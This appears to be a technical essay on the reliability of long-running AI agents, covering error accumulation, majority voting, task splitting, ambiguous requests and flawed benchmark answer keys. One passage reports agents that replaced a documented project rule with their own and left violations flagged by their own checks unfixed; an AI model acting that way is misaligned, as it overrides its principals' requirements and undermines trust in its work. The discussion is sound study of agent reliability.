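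In the table below, a is 1%, and a contaminated run has a 20% chance per step of being resolved one way or the other, so a contamination lasts five steps on average. A run succeeds if it is clean at the end. Two of the repair rates, 19% and 72%, come from Rahman and colleagues' study, where they are the shares of runs that agents still completed after a first mistake. They only roughly approximate the chance of repairing a single mistake.

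| Chance that a contamination ends in repair | Clean after 100 steps | Clean after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 19% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 72% | 74% | 6% |
| 99% | 94% | 87% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

A 1,000-step run that recovers after each mistake will make about ten of them. Avoiding every mistake is practically impossible, so success depends on repairing them. Raising the repair rate from 72% to 99% cuts the rate at which runs fail by a factor of about 28. Reducing the rate of new mistakes by the same factor would have the same effect.

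The last row resembles what von Neumann's circuits achieve. Mistakes keep occurring, but repair keeps their level constant, so the chance of being in a good state no longer depends on the length of the run. Any chance of irreparable damage, however small, eventually destroys this stability. Restoring an earlier checkpoint can raise the repair rate, but it can't reverse actions such as a completed payment.

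In every row with a chance of failure, the proportion of clean runs soon declines exponentially. With a repair rate of 72%, the half-life is about 256 steps. The success curve then looks like one with a constant hazard, although the chance of being in trouble at the next step is 1% for a clean run and more than 80% for a contaminated one. Fitting a half-life to success rates can't distinguish this process from independent errors, and only independent errors would satisfy a threshold theorem with a small ε.

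Voting at every step reduces *a*, the rate at which contamination begins. It may not help a run that is already contaminated, because the samples are all generated from the same mistaken history and may all contain the same wrong next step. MAKER relied entirely on reducing *a*, since it had no way to repair a mistake.

### Starting each step afresh

A designer can also limit how much history reaches each step. If every model call begins with a *fresh context*, containing only what that step needs, the model's input late in the run resembles its input near the beginning. Misread instructions, abandoned plans and other leftovers from earlier steps don't accumulate. MAKER works this way, which probably helps explain its steady error rate.

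A fresh context removes an earlier call's confusion, but if that call passes on a wrong result, the next call starts from it. The error may also be harder to detect there, because the new context lacks the evidence that would expose it.

Most tasks also lose information at each handoff. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* measures this loss in 600 research runs in which an agent searched the web. When a search returned exactly one result, the agent's next message used it 57.1% of the time. There were almost no chance matches. The measurement counts a result as lost even if the agent had no use for it, so it probably overstates the loss of useful information.

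Handing out work introduces another kind of error. Based on 1,012 annotated runs by teams of agents, the paper estimates that about one brief in sixteen goes off target, meaning the agent receiving it doesn't do the work asked. This estimate depends largely on one of the five agent frameworks in the sample, since the number of handoffs varied too little in most of the others. Multiplying 57.1% by the 93.9% of briefs that stay on target gives 53.6%, so each extra layer of agents would keep only about half of the findings that would otherwise reach the top agent. Two extra layers would keep 28.7%, and three 15.4%.

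In the paper's model, giving each agent a smaller context doesn't make up for this, even though a model loses track of more things as its context fills. An agent that handles b findings retains each with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the 57.1% above and δ was measured at about 0.34. For a single agent with N findings, that is C × N^(−δ). If two layers of agents share the same work, each agent handles √N findings, and a finding has to survive both layers. The two factors of (√N)^(−δ) multiply to N^(−δ), so the finding survives with probability C² × N^(−δ), which is lower than the single agent's by a factor of C. This assumes that C and δ are the same in both layers, but the paper measured C only for search results, and a summary of a long investigation may behave differently.

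Layering protects the agent at the top, whose context lasts for the entire run. Suppose the task produces 400 findings, and each item that enters this context has a 1% chance of being wrong. A single agent takes in all 400 and has a 1.8% chance of avoiding every error. With two layers, the top agent takes in 20 summaries and has an 82% chance. The paper weighs this protection against the lost findings and recommends two or three layers for typical workloads.

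The 82% assumes that a summary of 20 findings has the same 1% chance of being wrong as a single finding. If an error in any of the 20 made the summary wrong, the summary would be wrong 18% of the time, and the top agent's chance of avoiding every error would return to 1.8%. Splitting the work therefore protects the run only as far as the lower agents catch errors or leave them out of their summaries. The paper describes the formula as too harsh in another respect, because one wrong item in a long context often does no harm.

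Splitting also saves money on large tasks. In the production sessions the paper analyses, the number of tokens a single agent processed grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 1.39, because the agent reread much of its history at every round. At equal cost, two layers deliver more findings than one agent once a task involves about 400 findings. Below that, the losses at the handoff outweigh the savings.

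Mittal tested a milder version of the same remedy, keeping the number of steps the same but showing the model only a record of the current state and the most recent turns. Success declined faster this way, with the log-odds falling by 0.69 for each doubling of the number of steps, compared with 0.44 with the full history. At these rates, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 4-step tasks would succeed about 34% of the time on 32-step tasks with the shortened history and about 52% with the full history.

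MAKER could safely discard its history because solving the puzzle never requires it. In a software project or a legal case, nobody knows in advance which detail from step 40 will matter at step 400.

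## What if a step has no agreed correct output?

The error rates in the earlier studies all depend on a settled set of correct outputs, which a truth table provides for a logic gate and the written strategy provided for MAKER. Most of the work people give agents comes with only a few sentences of instructions, and whether an output is wrong depends on what those sentences meant.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions meant to cover everything from single logic gates to networks with human operators. It distinguishes a system's *function*, what people intend it to do, from its *functional specification*, the written description of that function. A system fails if it departs from the specification, or if it follows the specification but the specification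 describes the function badly. Avižienis and colleagues call a flaw in the description a *specification fault*, which can be an omission, a misinterpretation, an unwarranted assumption or a typing mistake. People may recognise this second kind of failure only from its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable".

A logic gate's truth table defines the gate's function and specifies the correct output for each input. An agent's per-step error rate is comparable to gate noise only if the step also has a specification and that specification describes what the requester needs.

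### Deleting the old log files

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to delete the old log files on a server. The agent can delete the wrong files for three different reasons.

**The agent misreads a clear request.** The administrator asks it to delete every log file not modified for 90 days. The agent goes by creation date instead and deletes a log that an application was writing to that morning. The instruction specifies which files to delete, so this is an error in the sense of the threshold theorems, like the roughly one in sixteen briefs that go off target when agents delegate work. A majority vote can correct it if most samples interpret the instruction correctly.

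**The request has several reasonable readings.** The administrator writes only "delete the old log files", meaning those from before last month's move to a new server. The agent could just as reasonably take "old" to mean older than 30 days. A correct output exists, but the agent can't identify it from the prompt. An agent that picks the wrong reading fails even though it followed its instructions.

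**The requester has not decided.** Some of the files are audit logs, which record who logged in and when. The administrator has never considered whether to keep them. Until the administrator decides, deleting them is neither right nor wrong, and the step has no error rate. But a fact the administrator doesn't know can settle the matter. If company policy requires audit logs to be kept for a year, deleting a recent one is a mistake, even if the administrator would have approved the deletion.

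### Voting on a reading

When a request has several readings, the samples vote on the readings. Suppose that 70% of samples take "old" to mean older than 30 days, and the other 30% take it to mean from before the move. A majority vote then chooses the 30-day reading with these probabilities:

| Voters | 30-day reading wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% |
| 101 | more than 99.99% |

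These figures don't depend on what the administrator meant. If the administrator meant the files from before the move, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a vote of 101 samples is almost never right.

Voting converges on the most common answer, as it does when samples share a mistake, but a better model can't prevent this. At MAKER's step 10,241, the prompt contained everything needed to find the right move, and a more careful model would have found it. Here, the deciding fact is missing. Suppose 60% of the administrators who write this sentence mean 30 days and 40% mean the move. A single sample, which picks 30 days 70% of the time, then matches the administrator's meaning 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). An endless vote always picks 30 days, so it matches 60% of the time. No method that uses only the sentence can do better.

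Even with the same model and samples, the measured error rate also depends on which reading the answer key's writer chooses. If the key follows the 30-day reading, e is 30% and voting makes the step more reliable. If it follows the other reading, e is 70%, which is above the threshold of one half, so voting makes the step less reliable.

A vote can also hide that the request was unclear. MAKER accepts an answer once it leads by three votes. Under that rule, the 30-day reading would win about 93% of the time, after an average of 6.4 samples, compared with about three for an easy step. The extra samples would be the only sign of ambiguity, and the program would pass the winning reading to the next step as usual.

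A designer could treat a split vote as a reason to ask the requester. ClarifyGPT, a system for writing code, samples several programs and generates questions from differences in their behaviour. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a way to filter such questions, reports that many of ClarifyGPT's are unnecessary. This is unsurprising, since two programs can behave differently because one has a bug. *CONTRA* also reports that models left to decide whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. A unanimous vote doesn't prove that a request was clear, because all the samples may follow the same reading of an ambiguous sentence.

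*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent to rate how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its own action. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference that the request doesn't state. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. The method relies on the model to notice that information is missing, which the experiments below suggest is the difficult part.

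### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers usually avoid these problems by testing agents on tasks with an answer key, but the keys are often unreliable even when experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair tasks. The agent is given a description of a problem, and hidden tests are used to judge whether its fix is correct. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

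OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the task description didn't mention. One such test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't include. For example, one description reports a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests also cover two others.

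OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the set would be flawed. But the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept incomplete work, because it excluded tasks that o3 solved every time.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher supervising a set of agents judged 200 of those broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed toward the wrong behaviour. Some tests were so incomplete that partial fixes passed. The two reviews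 also differed on what was wrong with many tasks. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

Flawed answer keys distort the measured effect of voting. On the SymPy task, if most samples fix only the bug described, the vote returns a fix that matches the description but fails the tests. Adding voters makes that recorded failure more certain. Some of the error floors that researchers attribute to models may therefore come from the keys, as probably happened with the misprinted option in the Colombian law test.

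Even a few errors in the answer key would matter for a calibration like MAKER's, which implied a 98.9% chance of a perfect run. If the key had wrongly rejected correct answers on 1% of steps, the measured error rate would have been about 1.2% instead of 0.22%, and the same formula would have predicted a 14% chance. A key that accepted wrong answers would have made the system look more reliable than it was. Measuring an error rate of 0.2% requires a key that is wrong on far fewer than 0.2% of steps.

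### Experts disagree about where an error is

Physics questions, like software tasks, can lack an agreed correct answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. In 16 of them, the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. Some others had several defensible answers. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, so a model that uses one million, an equally standard choice, receives no credit.

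Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether experts could agree on the first false step in a model's reasoning. In a pilot study, six annotators independently reviewed 18 numbered solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct 93.0% of the time, and on whether the solution contained an error 85.9% of the time. They named the same first false step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counts as agreement.

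The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues adopted the rule that trying an unsuitable approach is not an error, but making a false claim while trying it is. Disagreement remained in the main study, which compared labels from physicists with labels from language models that debated each solution. When both sources named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from choosing steps at random.

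Counts of runs with an error can therefore be fairly reliable even when estimates of when the errors happen are not. The hazard at each step depends on that timing, so two careful teams could find the same number of faulty runs but report different hazards. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed better on the first mistake in an agent's run, perhaps because wrong decisions are easier to identify than false statements in an argument.

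A wrong answer key can also lead models to report errors in correct steps. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models 50 sound solutions, each with a false answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The share of solutions that the models judged faulty was 58 percentage points higher than in the same test with the true answer. In 82.9% of the newly rejected solutions, the models blamed a step inside the argument.

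### Asking the requester

If the requester knows the answer, the agent can ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking helps. They used a language model to turn the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. Agents received the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full description.

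When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than agents with only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. The better agents explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

Without that requirement, agents seldom asked questions. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a full description or a summary and let it choose whether to ask. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 74% of the time. A prompt that strongly encouraged questions raised this to 89%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With a prompt that moderately encouraged questions, Llama 3.1 70B asked them even for about 95% of the full descriptions. The summaries left out more technical detail than real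 users' vague reports usually do, so gaps in real requests are probably harder to notice.

Newer models also struggle to notice gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), human annotators removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps.

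With complete information, the four models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to find the gaps themselves, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed only 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks. This drop is larger than we should expect in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass without asking.

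Their study also shows why it is hard to settle a specification before work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent saw the data.

However, an answer can come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld one piece of information and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. For tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, these were the probabilities that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

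| When the agent learned the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Information about which data to use kept its value somewhat longer, though it also stopped helping by 70% of the way through. These estimates are rough because none draws on more than 28 task-model combinations. They fit the idea of a contaminated run, since every action based on a mistaken goal adds work that the agent must undo.

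Gulati and colleagues then let three models choose when to ask questions, in 300 sessions on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time the first two models asked, an answer about the goal would have helped little.

### When the requester doesn't know either

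Asking the requester doesn't work if they can't answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

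Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks around this situation. In one, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, but an agent can work it out from the records. Each task has five requirements, and the initial instruction covers at most two of them. After a failed submission, a simulated user reports a visible consequence, such as the double charge, and revises the instruction.

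These are the success rates for five of the models they tested:

| Model | All requirements stated | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, by the fourth submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

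The first column shows that the models could do most of this work when given all the requirements. With the partial instruction, they did better when prompted to treat it as evidence of the user's needs than when prompted to follow it literally. Feedback also helped, but the agents often fixed the problem the user described without satisfying the rule behind it. The frontier models met only 45% of the reported requirements in their next submission.

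In an audit of 100 failed attempts, Liu and colleagues attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 25 of the 100, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own and kept using it in later submissions. In another 21, the agent never fixed a violation that its own check had displayed. Voting might correct some of these mistakes, since the evidence was available and other samples might use it. Liu and colleagues didn't test that, and their results don't show whether samples of the same task would overlook the same evidence.

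### Does splitting the task remove the ambiguity?

A defender of voting can reply that a designer should keep dividing a task until every step has one correct output. The administrator's request might become four steps: list the files in the log folder, read each file's modification date, select the files older than 30 days, and delete them. Each step is as definite as a move in the Towers of Hanoi, and voting can make each one very reliable.

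Dividing the task into steps fixes what "old" means, which folder to search and which date to use. If the administrator meant the files from before the move, the agent can delete the wrong files even if every step returns its correct output. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, each component meets its specification, and the whole system fails because of a specification fault. Voting can't detect this, because each sample is given only its own step.

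The designer could also have samples vote on how to divide the task, as MAKER's multiplication version does. In multiplication, a way of dividing the task is correct if it leads to the right product. But for the log files, the votes would all be based on the same ambiguous sentence, so the most common interpretation would win again.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple form of the proposal, in which an agent first writes a plan and then carries it out. Given the partial instruction, none of the three models solved more tasks when it planned first. GPT-5.6 Luna solved two of 64 tasks with or without the plan, Kimi K3 fell from 14 to 11, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 16 to 14. Changes of two or three tasks could be due to chance, but the share of individual requirements met also fell by 13.5 percentage points for Kimi K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek, while it rose by 4.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Liu and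 colleagues found that agents often stopped exploring too soon, then wrote and carried out plans that covered only part of the task.

This experiment used one plan per task and no voting, so it doesn't rule out better ways of dividing work. A designer could let the agent explore before it divides the task and revise the division when it finds something unexpected. HiL-Bench suggests both would help, since most gaps weren't visible in the task description.

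Splitting a task does make some choices easier to inspect. If a plan includes the line "select files older than 30 days", an administrator who knows what "old" should mean can correct it before the agent deletes anything. The audit logs are less protected, because an administrator who has never heard of the retention policy may approve a plan that breaks it.

The agent can satisfy the administrator only if the designer divided the task according to the right reading of the request. If the chance of that is 60%, and voting gives the steps a 98.9% chance of containing no errors, the agent deletes the right files about 59% of the time. Perfect voting would add less than one percentage point, while asking the administrator what "old" means before starting could add up to 40.

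## Can a vote work when there are countless possible answers?

Suppose the administrator has settled the question and wants every log file older than 30 days deleted. The step now has a correct result, but an agent can write the command in many ways. It can end a `find` command with `-delete` or make it run `rm` on each file, put the options in a different order, or write a short script instead. Five samples might be five different correct commands. Three copies of a logic gate always produce a majority, but when a step returns a command, a program or a paragraph, the samples might all differ, leaving no majority.

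### Winning without a majority

A vote can choose the most common answer even if that answer gets less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a step 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 70 wrong answers, each with a probability of 1%. With 25 samples, the right answer gets a majority less than 2% of the time, but it gets the most votes about 99% of the time.

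Now suppose the model is still right 30% of the time, but one wrong answer has a probability of 35%, and 35 others have 1% each. If the program breaks ties at random, these are the chances that the right answer wins:

| Samples | Errors scattered over 70 answers | One wrong answer at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 53% | 39% |
| 25 | 99% | 38% |
| 100 | more than 99.99% | 27% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 2.5% |

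Even with the popular wrong answer, a small vote helps because it discards the scattered errors. In larger votes, the wrong answer wins because of its five-point lead.

The outcome of a large vote depends on the *gap*, γ, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. The gap is 0.29 when the errors scatter and −0.05 when one wrong answer is popular. If a step has only two possible answers, γ is positive exactly when the model is right more than half the time, which is Condorcet's condition.

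Some systems still require a large share of the votes. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a program that groups matching samples and returns no answer if the largest group contains less than a set share of them. With the 70 scattered errors and a cutoff of one half, it would return no answer about 98% of the time, even though the most common answer is nearly always right.

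### How many samples are enough

For a run of s steps, the sampling theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* asks for

m = 2 ln(As/δ) / γ²

independent samples per step, where A is the number of possible wrong answers, γ the smallest gap at any step and δ the acceptable probability of an error anywhere in the run.

The proof first compares the right answer with a single wrong answer. The difference between their shares of the votes is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, and its expected value is at least γ in the right answer's favor. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that this difference is zero or negative to exp(−mγ²/2). The chance that at least one of the A wrong answers catches up is at most A times this bound. The formula for m makes that at most δ/s, so the chance of an error in at least one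 of the s steps is at most δ.

In the earlier million-step example, which has a gap γ of 0.5, raising the number of possible wrong answers A from ten to a billion increases the samples needed per step only from 166 to 314. Keeping A at ten and reducing γ to 0.05 increases them to about 16,600. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality instead gives a sample count that does not depend on A, 8 ln(2s/δ)/γ², which is 612 in the original example. Having countless possible answers therefore does not by itself prevent a vote from working.

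The formula often overestimates how many samples are needed. In the example with 70 scattered errors, it gives about 540 per step for a million steps. A bound that uses the probabilities 30% and 1%, instead of only their difference, shows that about 100 are enough. But any method that relies on sampling alone needs many samples when the gap is small. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves that on its hardest two-answer task the number of samples needed also grows as 1/γ².

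A designer chooses δ and can usually estimate s. The value of A is unknown but hardly matters. The important unknown is γ, which has to be positive at every step, including the hardest. Measuring γ requires knowing the right answer, because the votes show only how far the leading answer is ahead of the next one, not whether the leading answer is right.

In the paper's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to multiply a number, add another and keep the last 16 digits at each of 16 steps, so each step had ten quadrillion possible outputs. The model's overall error rate was 4.9% per step, but it varied too sharply between steps for a single rate to describe the data. Votes of 15 samples chose the right number at all 96 steps of six chains. However, votes that fail about 3% of the time could also produce that result, and that failure rate would ruin a long run.

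### When do two answers count as the same?

Exact matching works for comparing two 16-digit numbers, but it treats `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` as different commands although they do the same thing. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad et al., 2024) reports that when models were asked for shell commands, five samples produced no majority command in 86% of cases. Exact-match voting over ten samples raised the success rate from 27.1% to 28.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

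A vote can choose the wrong answer when the right one has several spellings. Suppose 60% of samples are right but divide equally among four spellings, while 20% give the same wrong command, spelled the same way. Each correct spelling gets 15% of the votes and the wrong command gets 20%. Splitting the correct votes has turned a 40-point lead into a 5-point deficit, so adding samples makes the wrong command more likely to win.

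The simplest remedy is a program that *normalises* each output before counting, for instance by sorting a command's options alphabetically. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same output, but it removes only the differences its designer anticipated.

Splitting wrong answers, however, helps the vote, as it did at MAKER's step 10,241. A more lenient rule that compared only the moves would have combined the wrong votes there.

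Lenient rules can also merge a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose 60% of samples read an invoice total correctly and 30% swap two of its digits. If the rule treats these totals as equal, they form a group with 90% of the votes. A program that picks a member of that group at random will choose the wrong total a third of the time, however many samples it draws. Exact matching would choose the right total about 95% of the time with 25 samples, and almost always with 100.

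Random mistakes in comparing answers do less damage than consistent ones. If there are two answers and each sample lands in the wrong group with probability c, independently of the others, the gap between them shrinks from γ to (1 − 2c)γ. Von Neumann's gate noise reduced a bit's margin over a coin toss by the same factor. With c at 10%, the vote needs about 56% more samples. But a rule that always confuses the same two answers creates an error floor that more samples can't lower. A fixed program makes the same mistake every time, and a language model judging the same pair of answers often does too.

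### Running the programs

Programs that solve the same problem rarely have the same text, but a computer can run them and compare their outputs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran every sampled program on the same inputs, without using the correct outputs. A program scored a point whenever its output on an input matched another program's, and they chose the program with the highest score. This rule still gives two good programs credit for the inputs they agree on if they differ on one unusual case, while requiring identical outputs on every input would separate them.

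They drew 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A single program was right 30.8% of the time and the vote was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved more than half of the improvement possible from choosing perfectly among the samples.

Single programs from a related model that reasons before answering were correct 37.7% of the time. Comparing embeddings of the programs' text raised this to 48.1%. GenCluster, a system that groups programs with identical outputs and has a model rank the groups, reached 52.7%. Launer and colleagues report that their vote, which doesn't use a model to judge the programs, did about as well as GenCluster or better.

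The inputs determine which programs appear to agree. If no test list contains duplicates, a sorting program that deletes duplicates will match a correct one. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that votes did much worse with random inputs than with a benchmark's own test inputs, which Launer and colleagues used. Inputs that break a problem's rules can make correct programs appear to disagree, because the programs may handle them differently. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes GenCluster, which filters out such inputs by asking the model for several programs that check inputs and keeping an input only if at least 75% of them accept it. The vote on solutions therefore depends on an earlier vote on inputs.

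The designer also has to decide how closely the outputs must match. *Semantic Voting* (2026) rounds decimal numbers to six places so that tiny rounding differences don't split the vote among correct programs. When a program crashes, the method compares the type of error but ignores the message, which may change from run to run.

Voting by outputs assumes that wrong programs fail in different ways, or, as *UCoder* (2025) puts it, that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". *CoSPlay* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the largest group of programs with matching outputs converges to the correct group if the samples are independent and there are enough random inputs. More inputs can separate programs with different bugs, but programs built on the same misconception will match on every input.

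Launer and colleagues found substantial agreement among wrong programs. They also trained the model to reproduce its own votes, which made a single attempt more accurate. But the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to between 44% and 47%. They attribute the drop to votes that rewarded shared mistakes.

Running a program is also more dependable than asking a model to predict its output. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), running programs written by the model gpt-oss-20b overturned 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Having the model predict the same programs' outputs overturned none. The 15 votes came from only five questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

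### Asking a model which answers agree

Summaries and explanations can't be run like programs to compare their outputs. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) proposed putting all the samples into one prompt and asking a model to select the most consistent one. The model's care in comparing them can vary. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives one example in which the model worked through the answers to a mathematics problem one by one, and another in which it chose among programs without comparing them.

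Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, measured how often such methods choose an answer from the true majority group. They drew ten samples per question from each of three models. For short answers, exact matching defined the majority, and for long ones GPT-4.1 decided which answers agreed. These are the averages:

| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
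|---|---|---|
| Picking a sample at random | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Comparing word overlap | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| Embeddings trained to recognise agreement | 97.8% | 92.4% |

Asking a model to choose beat a random pick by less than four points. The trained embeddings did much better. But if a run had to pick a member of the majority group at each of 20 long-answer steps, a 92.4% success rate per step would get it through all 20 only about 21% of the time. The long-answer figures also depend on GPT-4.1's own judgement of whether answers agree.

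Finding the majority more reliably improved accuracy only slightly. With Llama 3.3 70B, Universal Self-Consistency averaged 76.8% on long-answer tasks, and the trained embeddings averaged 77.6%. Oh and Lee note that Universal Self-Consistency sometimes chooses a better answer than the majority's, because the model reasons about the question as well as comparing the samples.

General-purpose embeddings were poor at comparing mathematical answers. On competition mathematics problems, a single sample from Llama 3.1 8B was right 39.4% of the time, and a vote with exact matching was right 52.5% of the time. A vote that compared answers with general-purpose embeddings was right only 43.9% of the time, which removed about two thirds of the gain. Training the embeddings on examples of agreeing answers raised accuracy to 50.4%. The Six Sigma Agent's grouping of invoice totals probably has the same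 problem.

### Voting on an agent's actions

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested voting on agents that browse websites. At every step, gpt-oss-120b proposed several actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a form. A model merged actions with the same meaning, for instance typing "N/A" and typing "Not found", and the agent carried out the most common one. These are the success rates on two sets of tasks:

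| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

The tasks in Online-Mind2Web take longer, averaging 17.4 steps compared with 8 to 12. Lee and colleagues think the success rate declined there because votes probably split between similar actions worded differently, even after merging. A popular wrong action would also cause a decline, and success rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Each figure for Online-Mind2Web comes from a single run, and a language model judged which tasks succeeded.

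Replacing the vote count with an *arbiter*, another model call that chooses among the proposed actions, raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% with five samples. Using ten arbiters that voted raised it to 30.7%. On WebArena-Lite, ten arbiters raised success from 42.4% to 44.6%, but twenty lowered it to 42.0%, slightly below plain voting.

An arbiter can add errors of its own, like the noisy voting gates in von Neumann's circuits. Lee and colleagues found that arbiters helped when the samples disagreed but sometimes overruled a correct action that nearly all the samples had proposed. They therefore call an arbiter only when the vote is close, which improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than drawing many samples at every step. Failed runs tended to have closer votes than successful ones, particularly in later steps. A close vote is therefore a useful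 warning, but an arbiter called only on close votes will never review a mistake that nearly every sample shares.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Soft Self-Consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not require answers to match. It scores each action by the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote them, and chooses the action with the highest score. With ten samples from CodeLlama-34B, it succeeded on 24.6% of online shopping tasks, compared with 18.0% for exact-match voting. On simulated household tasks, the figures were 25.2% and 20.5%. On shell commands, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

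Likelihood scoring works even when every sample is different, but it doesn't combine the support for answers that mean the same thing, and it favours mistakes the model makes confidently. Many companies don't release their models' token probabilities, so the researchers sometimes scored GPT-4's actions with a smaller open model. This still beat exact-match voting by up to four points on the shopping tasks.

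A more recent method uses token probabilities to discard samples and weight the remaining votes. Lee and colleagues found that it scored 43.8% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for plain voting. On Online-Mind2Web, its versions scored 18.3% to 24.7%, below the 27.4% of a single arbiter.

Designers can sometimes avoid these methods by voting on something that a program can compare exactly. For the old log files, each sample's command could first list the files it would delete, without deleting them. Two commands with the same list would count as the same answer, even if the agent had written them differently.

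## Are agent errors random, arbitrary or adversarial?

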